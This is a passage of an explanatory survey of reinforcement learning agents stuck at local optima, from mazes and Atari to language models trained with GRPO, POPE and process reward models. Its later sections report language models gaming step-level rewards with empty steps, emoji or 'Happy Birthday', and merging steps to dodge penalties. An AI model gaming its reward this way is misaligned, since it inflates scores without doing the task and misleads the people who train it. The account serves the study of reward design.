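In this example, circling is a trap at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9999, it beats riding to the goal unless the reward for arriving is more than about 2,500. A long, narrow loop pointing at the goal would be better still, earning almost 0.5 per metre. In this second case, the reward for progress is misspecified and the circling agent hasn't found the best way to exploit it. Whether the 1998 bicycle had a better option also depends on its discount factor and its reward for arriving.

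Subtracting the same amount for moving away fixes this. The reward becomes r = k(dₜ − dₜ₊₁), so a full lap earns nothing. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with a potential of −kd, which is zero at the goal. Ng and colleagues also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

Rewarding every metre of progress seems reasonable when each step is judged separately. Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts often judge rewards this way. They asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid where it must quench its thirst before it can eat. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. If the agent earns as much for being hungry but not thirsty as it does for having eaten, its best strategy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

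Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to use rewards to rate how good each state and action was compared with others, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. Booth and colleagues also found that a reward could work well with one discount factor and badly with another. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

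*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on shaping rewards that could change the best policy. Such a reward may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it preserves the best policy, so the designer has to check.

*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) trained agents to ride a simulated bicycle along set paths that included full circles, slaloms and lane changes. Training used a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that usually become harder. The agents kept the bicycle upright while following these paths at 2 to 7 metres per second.

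### The hallway with two goals

The hopper and the car lose reward by exploring, while the agent in the Hallway experiment has to leave a reward it already has in order to find a larger one. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment, in which the agent controlled the velocity of a small sphere that started at one end of a long, narrow room. A goal near the start gave a reward of at most 0.1, and a goal at the far end gave 1.0. Each reward increased as the sphere approached that goal.

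*Soft actor-critic*, a common method for continuous actions, encourages the agent to vary its actions, much like an entropy bonus. The agent found the near goal and stayed there. Random changes in velocity rarely carry the sphere far. If it moved one unit left or right at random at each step, it would typically need about 10,000 steps to get 100 units from its starting point.

If each goal gives its full reward at every step the sphere stays there, then at γ = 0.99 the far goal is worth more unless it takes at least 230 steps longer to reach. In the experiment, an agent with a separate exploration policy learned to go to the far goal under the same reward, which suggests that stopping early was a local optimum.

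Whitney and colleagues call this method DEEP. It learns two policies from the same experience. The *task policy* trains only on the real reward, and the *exploration policy* trains only on a bonus of 1/√N, where N measures how often the agent has tried similar actions in similar states. During training, the agent combines the two by choosing action a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{T(a)\,E(a)}{\sum_b T(b)\,E(b)}$$

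where T(a) is the action's probability under the task policy and E(a) is its probability under the exploration policy.

Suppose the sphere is at the near goal and the task policy gives staying a probability of 90% and leaving 10%. If the exploration policy gives staying 5% and leaving 95%, multiplying the two policies' probabilities gives 0.045 for staying and 0.095 for leaving, so the agent leaves 68% of the time. But once the task policy gives staying 99.9%, the agent leaves only about 2% of the time. DEEP therefore works best with a method like soft actor-critic, which keeps the task policy from putting too much probability on one action.

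When training ends, the designer can use the task policy alone, so the bonus no longer affects the agent's behaviour. Whitney and colleagues also tried a single policy that maximised the sum of separate value estimates for the reward and the bonus, but it did no better than adding the bonus to the reward. Agent57 also kept separate value estimates, but had many policies with different bonus weights.

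DEEP took longer than soft actor-critic to find the goal in a second version of the hallway, which had one very small goal close to the start. Random movements kept soft actor-critic's sphere near the start, so it soon hit the goal. DEEP spent more time covering the rest of the room.

On four standard control tasks, DEEP matched or slightly outperformed soft actor-critic. Its advantage was much larger when Whitney and colleagues made the rewards sparse and restricted the starting states. Adding a simple bonus to the reward was less reliable, and did worse than soft actor-critic alone on two of the four harder versions.

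The standard tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose designers adjusted each task until at least one learning agent could solve it. Many of these tasks start the agent in a wide range of states or give it a reward that increases gradually. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that an agent can escape a nearby reward.

### A maze where getting closer leads to a dead end

Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative that ignores the reward during the search. They used a simulated robot with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. A neural network controlled the robot, and evolution improved the network: the program tested many networks, selected those with the highest scores and made altered copies of them. In the ordinary version, a robot's score was

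$$f = b - d$$

where d is its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the test and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

Straight-line distance ignores walls. Suppose a dead end stops 20 units from the goal, while the only open route first takes the robot 100 units away. A robot in the dead end scores b − 20, and one well along the first part of the open route scores b − 100. Evolution therefore selects the robot in the dead end and discards the more useful one. The score is still highest at the goal, so ending up in the dead end is an exploration failure.

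*Novelty search* scores a robot by how different its behaviour is from that of other robots. Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as the place where the robot finished, and its novelty as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where the μᵢ are the k nearest finishing places among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. They used k = 15 and the squared distance. A robot that finishes one unit from each of its 15 nearest neighbours scores 1, while one that finishes 20 units from each scores 400.

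The program repeats four steps:

1. It tests a network and records where the robot finishes.
2. It calculates the robot's novelty.
3. It adds the finishing place to the archive if the novelty is high enough.
4. It makes new networks from those with the highest novelty.

Once many robots have finished in the dead end, going there earns a low score. A robot that gets slightly further along another route earns a high score, even if it is farther from the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop when one does.

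| Score used for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and the distance score about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. (Elsewhere Lehman and Stanley give the number of successes with the distance score as four instead of three.)

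They also trained a two-legged robot to walk, with a score equal to the squared distance it travelled in 15 seconds. Each test ended early if the robot fell. In more than 40% of the runs with this score, the robot settled on a movement of fewer than four steps. The best robot from each run travelled 2.88 metres on average, compared with 4.04 metres for novelty search. The longest walk was 6.8 metres with the distance score and 13.7 metres with novelty search.

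### Does novelty search get lost in large spaces?

One objection to novelty search is that it has no information about where the goal is, so it could wander forever when there are many ways to behave. The last column of the table supports this. With two outer walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and finish somewhere new just by setting off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about getting past walls. The distance score did no better, though, so returning to the ordinary reward would not have solved the problem.

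A large number of possible behaviours did not by itself prevent novelty search from working. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each test instead of once, which described its behaviour with 400 numbers. In the enclosed maze, novelty search still found the goal consistently and without a significant slowdown. The networks started small and grew during evolution, which may have helped by producing simple behaviours first.

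How the search defined different behaviour mattered more. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end could be as far from the goal as one on the right route, so the program treated them as the same. With a coarse grid of 16 squares, the program could distinguish distant places, and the search still worked, although it took about three times as many tests as before.

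The objection therefore applies when a robot can easily do something new without learning a useful skill. The enclosed maze prevented this because the robot soon had to get past walls to reach anywhere new, but not every task has such limits.

### Mixing novelty with reward

Conti and colleagues combined novelty search with *evolution strategies*, a method that makes thousands of randomly altered copies of one neural network, tests each copy for a whole episode and moves the original towards the better ones. If fᵢ is the score of copy i and εᵢ is its random alteration, the update is

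$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the size of the alterations. Each alteration changes the whole policy, but only slightly, so the method can still stop at a local optimum.

In one experiment, a simulated humanoid faced a three-sided enclosure and was rewarded only for the distance it travelled forward. Walking straight ahead led into the enclosure, so the humanoid had to go around it to get further. Agents trained on the reward alone walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs.

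Conti and colleagues then replaced the score with a weighted mixture of reward f and novelty N:

$$w f + (1-w)N$$

They put the two on a common scale before combining them. One version gave each a fixed weight of one half. Another started with w = 1, so it used only the reward, and lowered w by 0.05 whenever the best reward had not improved for 50 generations. It raised w again when the agent beat its best reward. The table gives median scores over ten runs. The open ground in the second column is the modified humanoid task.

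| Training score | Humanoid with a trap | Humanoid on open ground |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 5.3 | 8,098.5 |
| Novelty only | 16.5 | 6,010.5 |
| Equal mixture | 31.2 | 6,756.9 |
| Adaptive mixture | 37.1 | 7,923.1 |

The rewards differ between the two tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Novelty alone got the humanoid past the trap, but adding the reward took it much further. On open ground, constantly seeking novelty lowered the score. The adaptive mixture avoided most of this loss because it added novelty only when progress stopped. With this method, the humanoid walked into the trap at first and then found a way out.

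The three versions with novelty each trained five agents at once, while the reward-only version trained one. When some agents got stuck in the enclosure, the others had more reason to explore around it. Conti and colleagues thought both the novelty score and the group of agents helped, but they did not test them separately.

They also tried the methods on 12 Atari games, where they measured novelty from the contents of the console's memory at every step. Novelty alone beat reward alone in only two games. The equal mixture of novelty and reward beat reward alone in all five games where reward-only training had seemed to get stuck. No version scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge, which Go-Explore later solved by returning to places it had already found.

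In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent trained only on reward dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air, scoring 960. Surfacing interrupts the shooting but lets the submarine survive and score more later, so staying down was a local optimum. With novelty alone, the agent learned to surface in all five runs, but its median score rose only to 1,044.5. With an equal mixture of reward and novelty, the agent reached 2,329.7 because it also learned to shoot enemies better.

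The adaptive mixture stayed at 960 because its weight on the reward changed too slowly. Training lasted 200 generations and the weight could change only once every 50, so it could fall only from 1 to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every 10 generations, the agent learned to surface and scored about as well as with the equal mixture.

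## Language models trained on problems they rarely solve

Unlike the simulated robots, which started training without any skill, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it solves many problems on its first attempt. But it may never produce a right answer to the hardest problems in its training set, and it then learns as little from them as an untrained agent learns from Montezuma's Revenge.

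*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to a language model. An action is the choice of the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a program checks the final answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The discount factor is usually 1, so the difficulty is getting a reward at all.

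### A group of wrong answers teaches nothing

Many designers train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. DeepSeek introduced it to make PPO-style training cheaper, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. With GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and the program compares the answers with one another. If G answers receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

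$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1.

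If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give no gradient. The same happens if all eight are right. Giving −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer wouldn't help, because the formula subtracts the mean. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty can still change the model, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

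A group is therefore usable only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate per attempt | Usable groups of 8 | Usable groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model has to write about 1,000 answers to get one usable group of eight. This is a plateau rather than a local optimum, because solving the problem more often would always earn more reward.

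Problems that a model rarely solves are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of mathematics problems. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Many training programs skip problems whose answers all receive the same reward, including those the model fails on every attempt. This saves computing time, but the model can't learn from the problems it can't yet solve.

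### Four methods that failed without a first success

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, initially never solved. The model reads a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches leading out from the centre and ten points on each branch. It has to write out the path from the centre to a named end point. Even a model that picked a branch at random would be right one time in ten, provided it could follow the branch without mistakes.

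They began with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As expected, the model learned nothing. They then tried three existing methods for giving better feedback or producing more varied answers.

*VinePPO* is meant to provide a dense reward by estimating how much each step of an answer helped. It has the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then credits the step with the change in the success rate. On the large star, the model never succeeded from either point, so every step received zero credit.

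*Progress rewards* work in a similar way, except that a different model finishes the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh first used a helper based on the original model, which also never succeeded. They then tried two better helpers, which solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. These gave non-zero credit to roughly half of the steps, but the model being trained still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated words or characters. They think the helpers differed too much from the model. A step that a helper knows how to continue from may be useless to a model that doesn't.

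The last method rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. Its formula gives wrong answers very large negative weights when the model almost always fails. Training became unstable, and the model again produced repeated characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

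All four methods worked on a small star with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. The methods could only improve a success rate that was already above zero.

### Easier stars

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept Dr. GRPO unchanged but trained the model on an equal mix of the large stars and stars with five branches of five points. The model learned to solve both kinds.

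Easier stars helped only if they required the skills needed for the harder ones. When the easier stars had two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the end point in the list of connections without searching. In both experiments, the average training reward stopped rising at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. This is an example of short-term reward capture, because the model settled on a habit that was enough for the easy half, although searching more branches would have earned reward on the hard half too.

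When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large stars with all three kinds of easier star, the model learned every kind. A designer therefore might not need to know in advance which easier problems will help.

One of the helpers, trained only on stars with five branches of five points, still solved about 65% of the large ones. At that rate, a group of five answers, the number used in these experiments, includes both right and wrong answers 88% of the time, so ordinary training can take over.

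The experiments used only one small model and one artificial task. Prakash and Buvanesh expect larger models to fail the same way on harder versions of the task, but did not test this.

### When easy problems slow learning

Qu and colleagues found that including easy problems in training could also limit improvement on hard ones. They selected competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained it on 256 of them with GRPO. Its success rate per attempt on these problems rose from 0.6% to 13.6%. When they added 256 easier problems, which the model already solved about 30% of the time, the success rate on the hard ones reached only 8.2%. With about 1,000 easier problems, it reached 2.2%.

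Part of the reason is that easy problems produce stronger gradients. If a single parameter determined the success rate p through the formula used for the corridor, the slope of p with respect to that parameter would be p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. Because all problems share the model's weights, the many updates from easy problems can also undo progress on hard ones. Qu and colleagues call this *ray interference*, a term from the 2019 work on plateaus. If each problem had its own parameters, the easy ones would improve sooner without affecting the hard ones.

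Qu and colleagues demonstrated this with one easy and one hard problem. The model took much longer to learn the hard problem when an unrelated easy one was added than when it trained on the hard one alone. A closely related easy problem did much less harm. They say in one place that it slightly sped up learning and in another that it slowed learning, so it is unclear whether it helped.

Training on easier problems still helped elsewhere. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained only on hard problems solved 49.6% of the problems per attempt, while one also trained on 1,000 easier problems solved 61.9%. A designer who looked only at this result would not notice that the higher-scoring model had stopped making progress on the hardest problems.

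Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more. An entropy bonus made its token choices almost random but didn't noticeably increase the number of problems it could solve. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts also failed, as it had on the star task.

### Starting from part of a solution

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. It prepares each hard problem in three steps:

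1. It divides the written solution at regular intervals and tests beginnings of different lengths.
2. It picks the shortest one from which the model finds a right answer at least once. If none works, it picks a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
3. It adds this beginning to the problem and tells the model to continue from there.

The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. It earns reward only for its own continuations and is not trained to copy the human text. Go-Explore also returned to a promising place before exploring, but POPE does this by adding text to the problem.

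| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easier | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easier, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

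The 16-attempt column gives the share of problems with at least one right answer. The model received no partial solutions in these tests. POPE prevented most of the damage from easier problems, and its advantage was largest when the mixture contained many of them. The hard problems in the table are the ones the model trained on, so HMMT, another mathematics competition, is a better test of whether the skill carries over. POPE added between 1 and 7 percentage points on HMMT. On the AIME, it added almost nothing when the mixture included 1,000 easier problems.

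Training the model to imitate the complete human solutions worked badly. Its success rate was 2.0% on the hard problems and fell from 48.1% to 33.9% on the AIME. Qu and colleagues think the human solutions differ too much from the way the model reasons, so copying them disrupts what it can already do.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a partial solution helps the model when it later has to start from nothing because the model often goes back over earlier steps while it works. It then practises reasoning from points near the start of the problem, which it can also reach without help. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the partial solution. As their explanation predicts, the model did better on problems with a partial solution and worse on those without one.

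### Why easier problems helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two results are partly compatible because the studies compared mixed training with different alternatives. On the large stars, training on hard problems alone achieved nothing, so adding easier stars could not make the result worse. Qu and colleagues' model did learn something from hard problems alone. It had failed each one 128 times during selection, but before training it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts on the final test. Adding easier problems slowed this learning, but the model still ended up much better than it started.

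The easier star problems were also more closely related to the hard ones than the easier competition problems were. The same search procedure solves a star of any size, so practice on medium stars prepares a model for large ones, while two competition problems may have nothing in common except that both are mathematics. Qu and colleagues' experiment with related and unrelated problems supports this explanation. But being related isn't enough, since training on stars with only two branches taught the model to stop searching too early.

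Nobody in these studies tested unrelated easy problems on the star task, or a graded series of very similar mathematics problems in Qu and colleagues' training. Such experiments could show how much the relation between problems and the starting success rate each contribute to the disagreement. For now, a designer has reason to add easier problems when the model never solves the hard ones, and to measure success on the hard ones separately.

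### Paying for every step

Designers can also make the reward denser by using a second network, called a *process reward model*, to score each step of the reasoning. The score usually estimates whether the step is correct. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to the reward for a correct final answer. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on a standard set of mathematics problems.

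The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. In one example, it had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and then steps of a single word or emoji, which still received small positive scores. The whole answer earned a return of 146.

The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model helps explain this. They had another model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing passes this test as easily as a useful one, because it leaves the solution no harder to finish. In their main experiments, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned 5.4 points, more than a right answer did.

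| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| The same, with capped scores | 30.3% |
| The same, with differences between scores | 30.7% |
| The same, with both changes | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from early in training, before performance fell further. The reward was misspecified, as in the boat race, because a model that maximised it would write empty steps for as long as it could.

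Capping the scores removes the reward for extra steps. The program subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The other change pays for the difference between one step's score and the next. If the scores before the final step are r₁ to r_{K−1}, the payments add up to

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

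Only the first score remains, however many steps the model writes. The scores cancel as they do in the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't fully apply because the model chooses its first step. Together, the two changes raised the result by less than one percentage point over rewarding right answers alone. They mainly prevented the step scores from doing harm.

### Judging an answer by its worst step

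Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the problem comes from adding the scores. One wrong step can ruin a proof, and several good steps elsewhere don't make up for it. They therefore use the lowest score in place of the sum. If w is the worst of n steps, the return from step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.8, and adding ten empty steps that score 0.9 each would raise it to 10.8. Under the sum, the third step is wrong but still has a positive return of 0.1, because the 0.7 after it is added to its own −0.6. The minimum is −0.6 with or without the empty steps. Under the minimum, the first three steps each receive −0.6 and the fourth receives zero.

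When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum, performance collapsed after 25 updates. The model described how it would approach the problem but did not solve it. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a model trained only on checked answers. Training with the minimum also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

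Using the minimum step score only delayed the exploit. After 270 updates, the model's step scores rose while its answers got worse. It had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model judges each step without seeing what follows, so its scores could not reflect that the answer would end there. The minimum also tends to favour short answers. If each step independently has a 95% chance of a good score, a ten-step answer avoids a bad step about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step answer.

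Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this exploit and raised the average to 53.3. Most of this model's lead over the one trained only on checked answers came from a single test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60.0. The two models were much closer on the other four tests, so the evidence that step scores improve the final result is weaker than it appears from the averages.

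Penalising steps can create the opposite problem. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) gave a model less reward for using more steps than necessary. The model first became more concise, then began to merge several steps into one paragraph, which counted as a single step. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing an answer into steps and scoring them, including using another language model as the judge. None gave a useful learning signal for any of the three model sizes tested. A score that seemed reasonable for linear algebra was quite different from one that suited logical inference.

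### Agents that fall into repetition

Language models can also act as agents that take a series of actions and receive a response after each one. *RAGEN* (2025) trained such agents on whole interactions and found a recurring failure it calls the *Echo Trap*, in which the agents collapse into repetitive patterns. The warning signs are a sharp drop in reward variability and sudden jumps in gradient size.

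The GRPO formula shows why less variable rewards are a bad sign. Once an agent responds to a situation almost identically each time, its attempts usually all succeed or all fail, and the group gives no gradient. Small differences in reward can also have a large effect, because the formula divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is close to zero. RAGEN's more stable version of training filters the interactions it learns from, adds a network that estimates values, and limits unstable gradients.

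*RAGEN* also found that agents hardly learned to reason unless the reward took account of their reasoning in detail. Otherwise, they adopted shallow strategies or wrote thoughts that did not match the situation. Designers therefore face a difficult choice, because the mathematics experiments show that models can easily exploit detailed rewards. Adding some checked final answers, as Cheng and colleagues did, is one way to limit this exploitation.

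### Losing variety without losing reward

Repetition lowers the entropy of a model's choice of tokens. Suppose a model can approach a problem in a familiar way that fails or in other ways that might succeed. If it chooses the familiar way 70% of the time, it has a 94% chance of trying something else at least once in eight attempts. If it chooses the familiar way 99% of the time, that chance falls to 8%. Training on problems that the familiar way solves can therefore make the model less likely to discover how to solve problems that it doesn't.

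GRPO makes it harder for rare choices to become likely again because, like PPO, it limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically to about 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Some designers raise the upper limit so that rare successes have more effect. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, a higher limit made entropy grow out of control. They explain that a single large update takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without teaching it the whole successful answer, so the model becomes less certain overall.

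Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports both problems in an agent that answers questions by searching. Entropy collapsed by step 30 in the first version and grew far too much in the next two. Raising the upper limit alone was not enough, and the fifth version used Clip-Cov, which restricts updates on the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy.

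Whether an entropy bonus helps seems to depend on how often the model already succeeds. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on ordinary mathematics problems. The bonus raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 10.0% to 16.1% with one attempt, and from 32.5% to 41.5% with 16 attempts. A smaller model's single-attempt score on the same test did not improve. Qu and colleagues used problems that the model almost never solved, and the bonus mostly added randomness.

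Liang and colleagues' own method estimates the direction in which each answer would change the model, then gives a larger reward to correct answers whose direction differs from those of other correct answers. Trained this way, the larger model scored 20.1% on the AIME with one attempt and 45.0% with 16.

Unlike plain GRPO, this method can produce a gradient when every answer is wrong, because it penalises unusual wrong answers more than typical ones. This penalty makes sense when a group also contains right answers, since a wrong answer similar to a right one may be a near miss. But if all the answers are wrong, it favours the most typical mistake. The method therefore may not help with problems the model never solves, and Liang and colleagues did not test it on problems chosen because the model never solves them.

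### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a language model anything new. On the *sharpening* view, training only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The usual test compares the model's success rate before and after training, first with one attempt per problem and then with many.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate for one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves the first problem and solves the second 92% of the time, but the trained model can solve only the first. Qu and colleagues report that several earlier studies found the same pattern: rewards rose during training, but the models solved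 fewer problems when given many attempts.

In one of Gao and colleagues' results, training seems almost entirely to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, an effect called sharpening. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score from 52.8% to 81.2% when the model drew tokens at random from its own probabilities, but only from 83.30% to 83.38% when it always picked the most likely token. The first gain is unusually large because the original model often produced strange characters when it drew tokens at random. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, also concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without expanding what it can do.

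The star task is stronger evidence for new abilities. The model never produced a right answer on the large stars during training with any of the four methods, but after practising on easier stars it solved new large ones. Sharpening can't easily explain this success, because the model had no right answers on the large stars to make more likely, although it did already have some success on the easier versions. Prakash and Buvanesh mention that Sun and colleagues used a similar strategy in a 2025 study of programming to get a model past zero reward.

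Qu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. POPE raised the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts from 7.4% to 42.5%, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it already solved easily. But a model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128. Raising that success rate to 10% would increase its chance of solving the problem within 16 attempts from 8% to 81%, which could also count as sharpening. POPE also uses human solutions, so its gains don't show what the model could have learned from rewards alone.

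The disagreement is partly about definitions. A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, training can only raise the probability of answers the model could already give. But if a solution needs ten unusual choices and the model makes each of them 1% of the time, it will find the solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts. In practice the model can't solve that problem, even though it can make each choice separately. Prakash and Buvanesh similarly describe how their model learned on the easier stars to follow a branch to its end, go back to the centre and try the next one. Once it could do this reliably, it no longer needed a long series of lucky choices to get a right answer on the large star.

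## What decides whether training escapes

Language models that had been earning zero reward began to earn some when designers changed the training problems. Agents in the other cases needed other changes, in some cases to the reward itself. In the table, "goal pays more" means that reaching the actual goal would earn more under the written reward than the behaviour the agent settled on.

| Case | Nearby reward | What hid the goal | Goal pays more? | What got training out |
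|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, pit worth 5 | A pit four steps away | Entering the pit ended the episode | Yes | Nothing within 600 episodes |
| Grid, pit worth 20 | The same pit | Nothing; the pit was the best choice | No | Only a new reward could |
| Fruit Market | Eating fruit at once | Trade needs a partner with spare fruit | Yes | A hunger penalty |
| Pitfall! | Avoiding small penalties | Few treasures among many penalties | Yes | Returning to known places, then exploring |
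| Montezuma's Revenge | None at first | Long, exact action sequences | Yes | The same, and partly novelty bonuses |
| Skiing | A fast run or a long delay | Gate penalties arrive at the finish | Depends on clipping and discounting | Unclipped rewards and a longer horizon |
| CoastRunners | Targets that reappear | Probably nothing | Apparently not | No escape reported |
| StarCraft II shields | Shields that recover | Nothing; the agents had already won | Not for a quick win | No escape reported |
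| StarCraft II, full game | A tie | Building and using an army | Yes | Human games or ready-made actions, in later systems |
| NetHack | Points near the surface | Dangerous levels and a very long game | Yes for going deeper, unclear for winning | Partly, denser rewards and varied behaviours |
| Hallway | A goal worth 0.1 | Random moves cover little distance | Yes | A separate exploration policy |
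| Hard maze | Getting close to the goal | Walls | Yes | Novelty search |
| Hard problems for language models | None, or easier problems | No right answers to learn from | Yes | Partial solutions or related easier problems |
| Scores for reasoning steps | Empty steps | Nothing | No | Capped scores and checked answers |

When reaching the goal earned more reward than the strategy agents had learned, the remedies mostly gave them experience they could not produce alone. More experience of the goal would not have helped in the cases where reaching it earned less. But people tend to write about failures that surprise them, so we would need a broader collection of tasks than these cases to learn how often training gets stuck or which tasks are risky.

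### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) assembled 155 tasks from common benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of Procgen games and 33 grid worlds. The tasks lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the same actions always had the same result. The team mapped every state of every task to compute the best policy exactly, then trained PPO on each task for five million steps.

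They also computed each action's value under random play, which is the average return from taking the action once and choosing at random from then on. In about two thirds of the tasks, an agent that always picked the action with the highest value would play perfectly.

| Is the action that looks best under random play truly best? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
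| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

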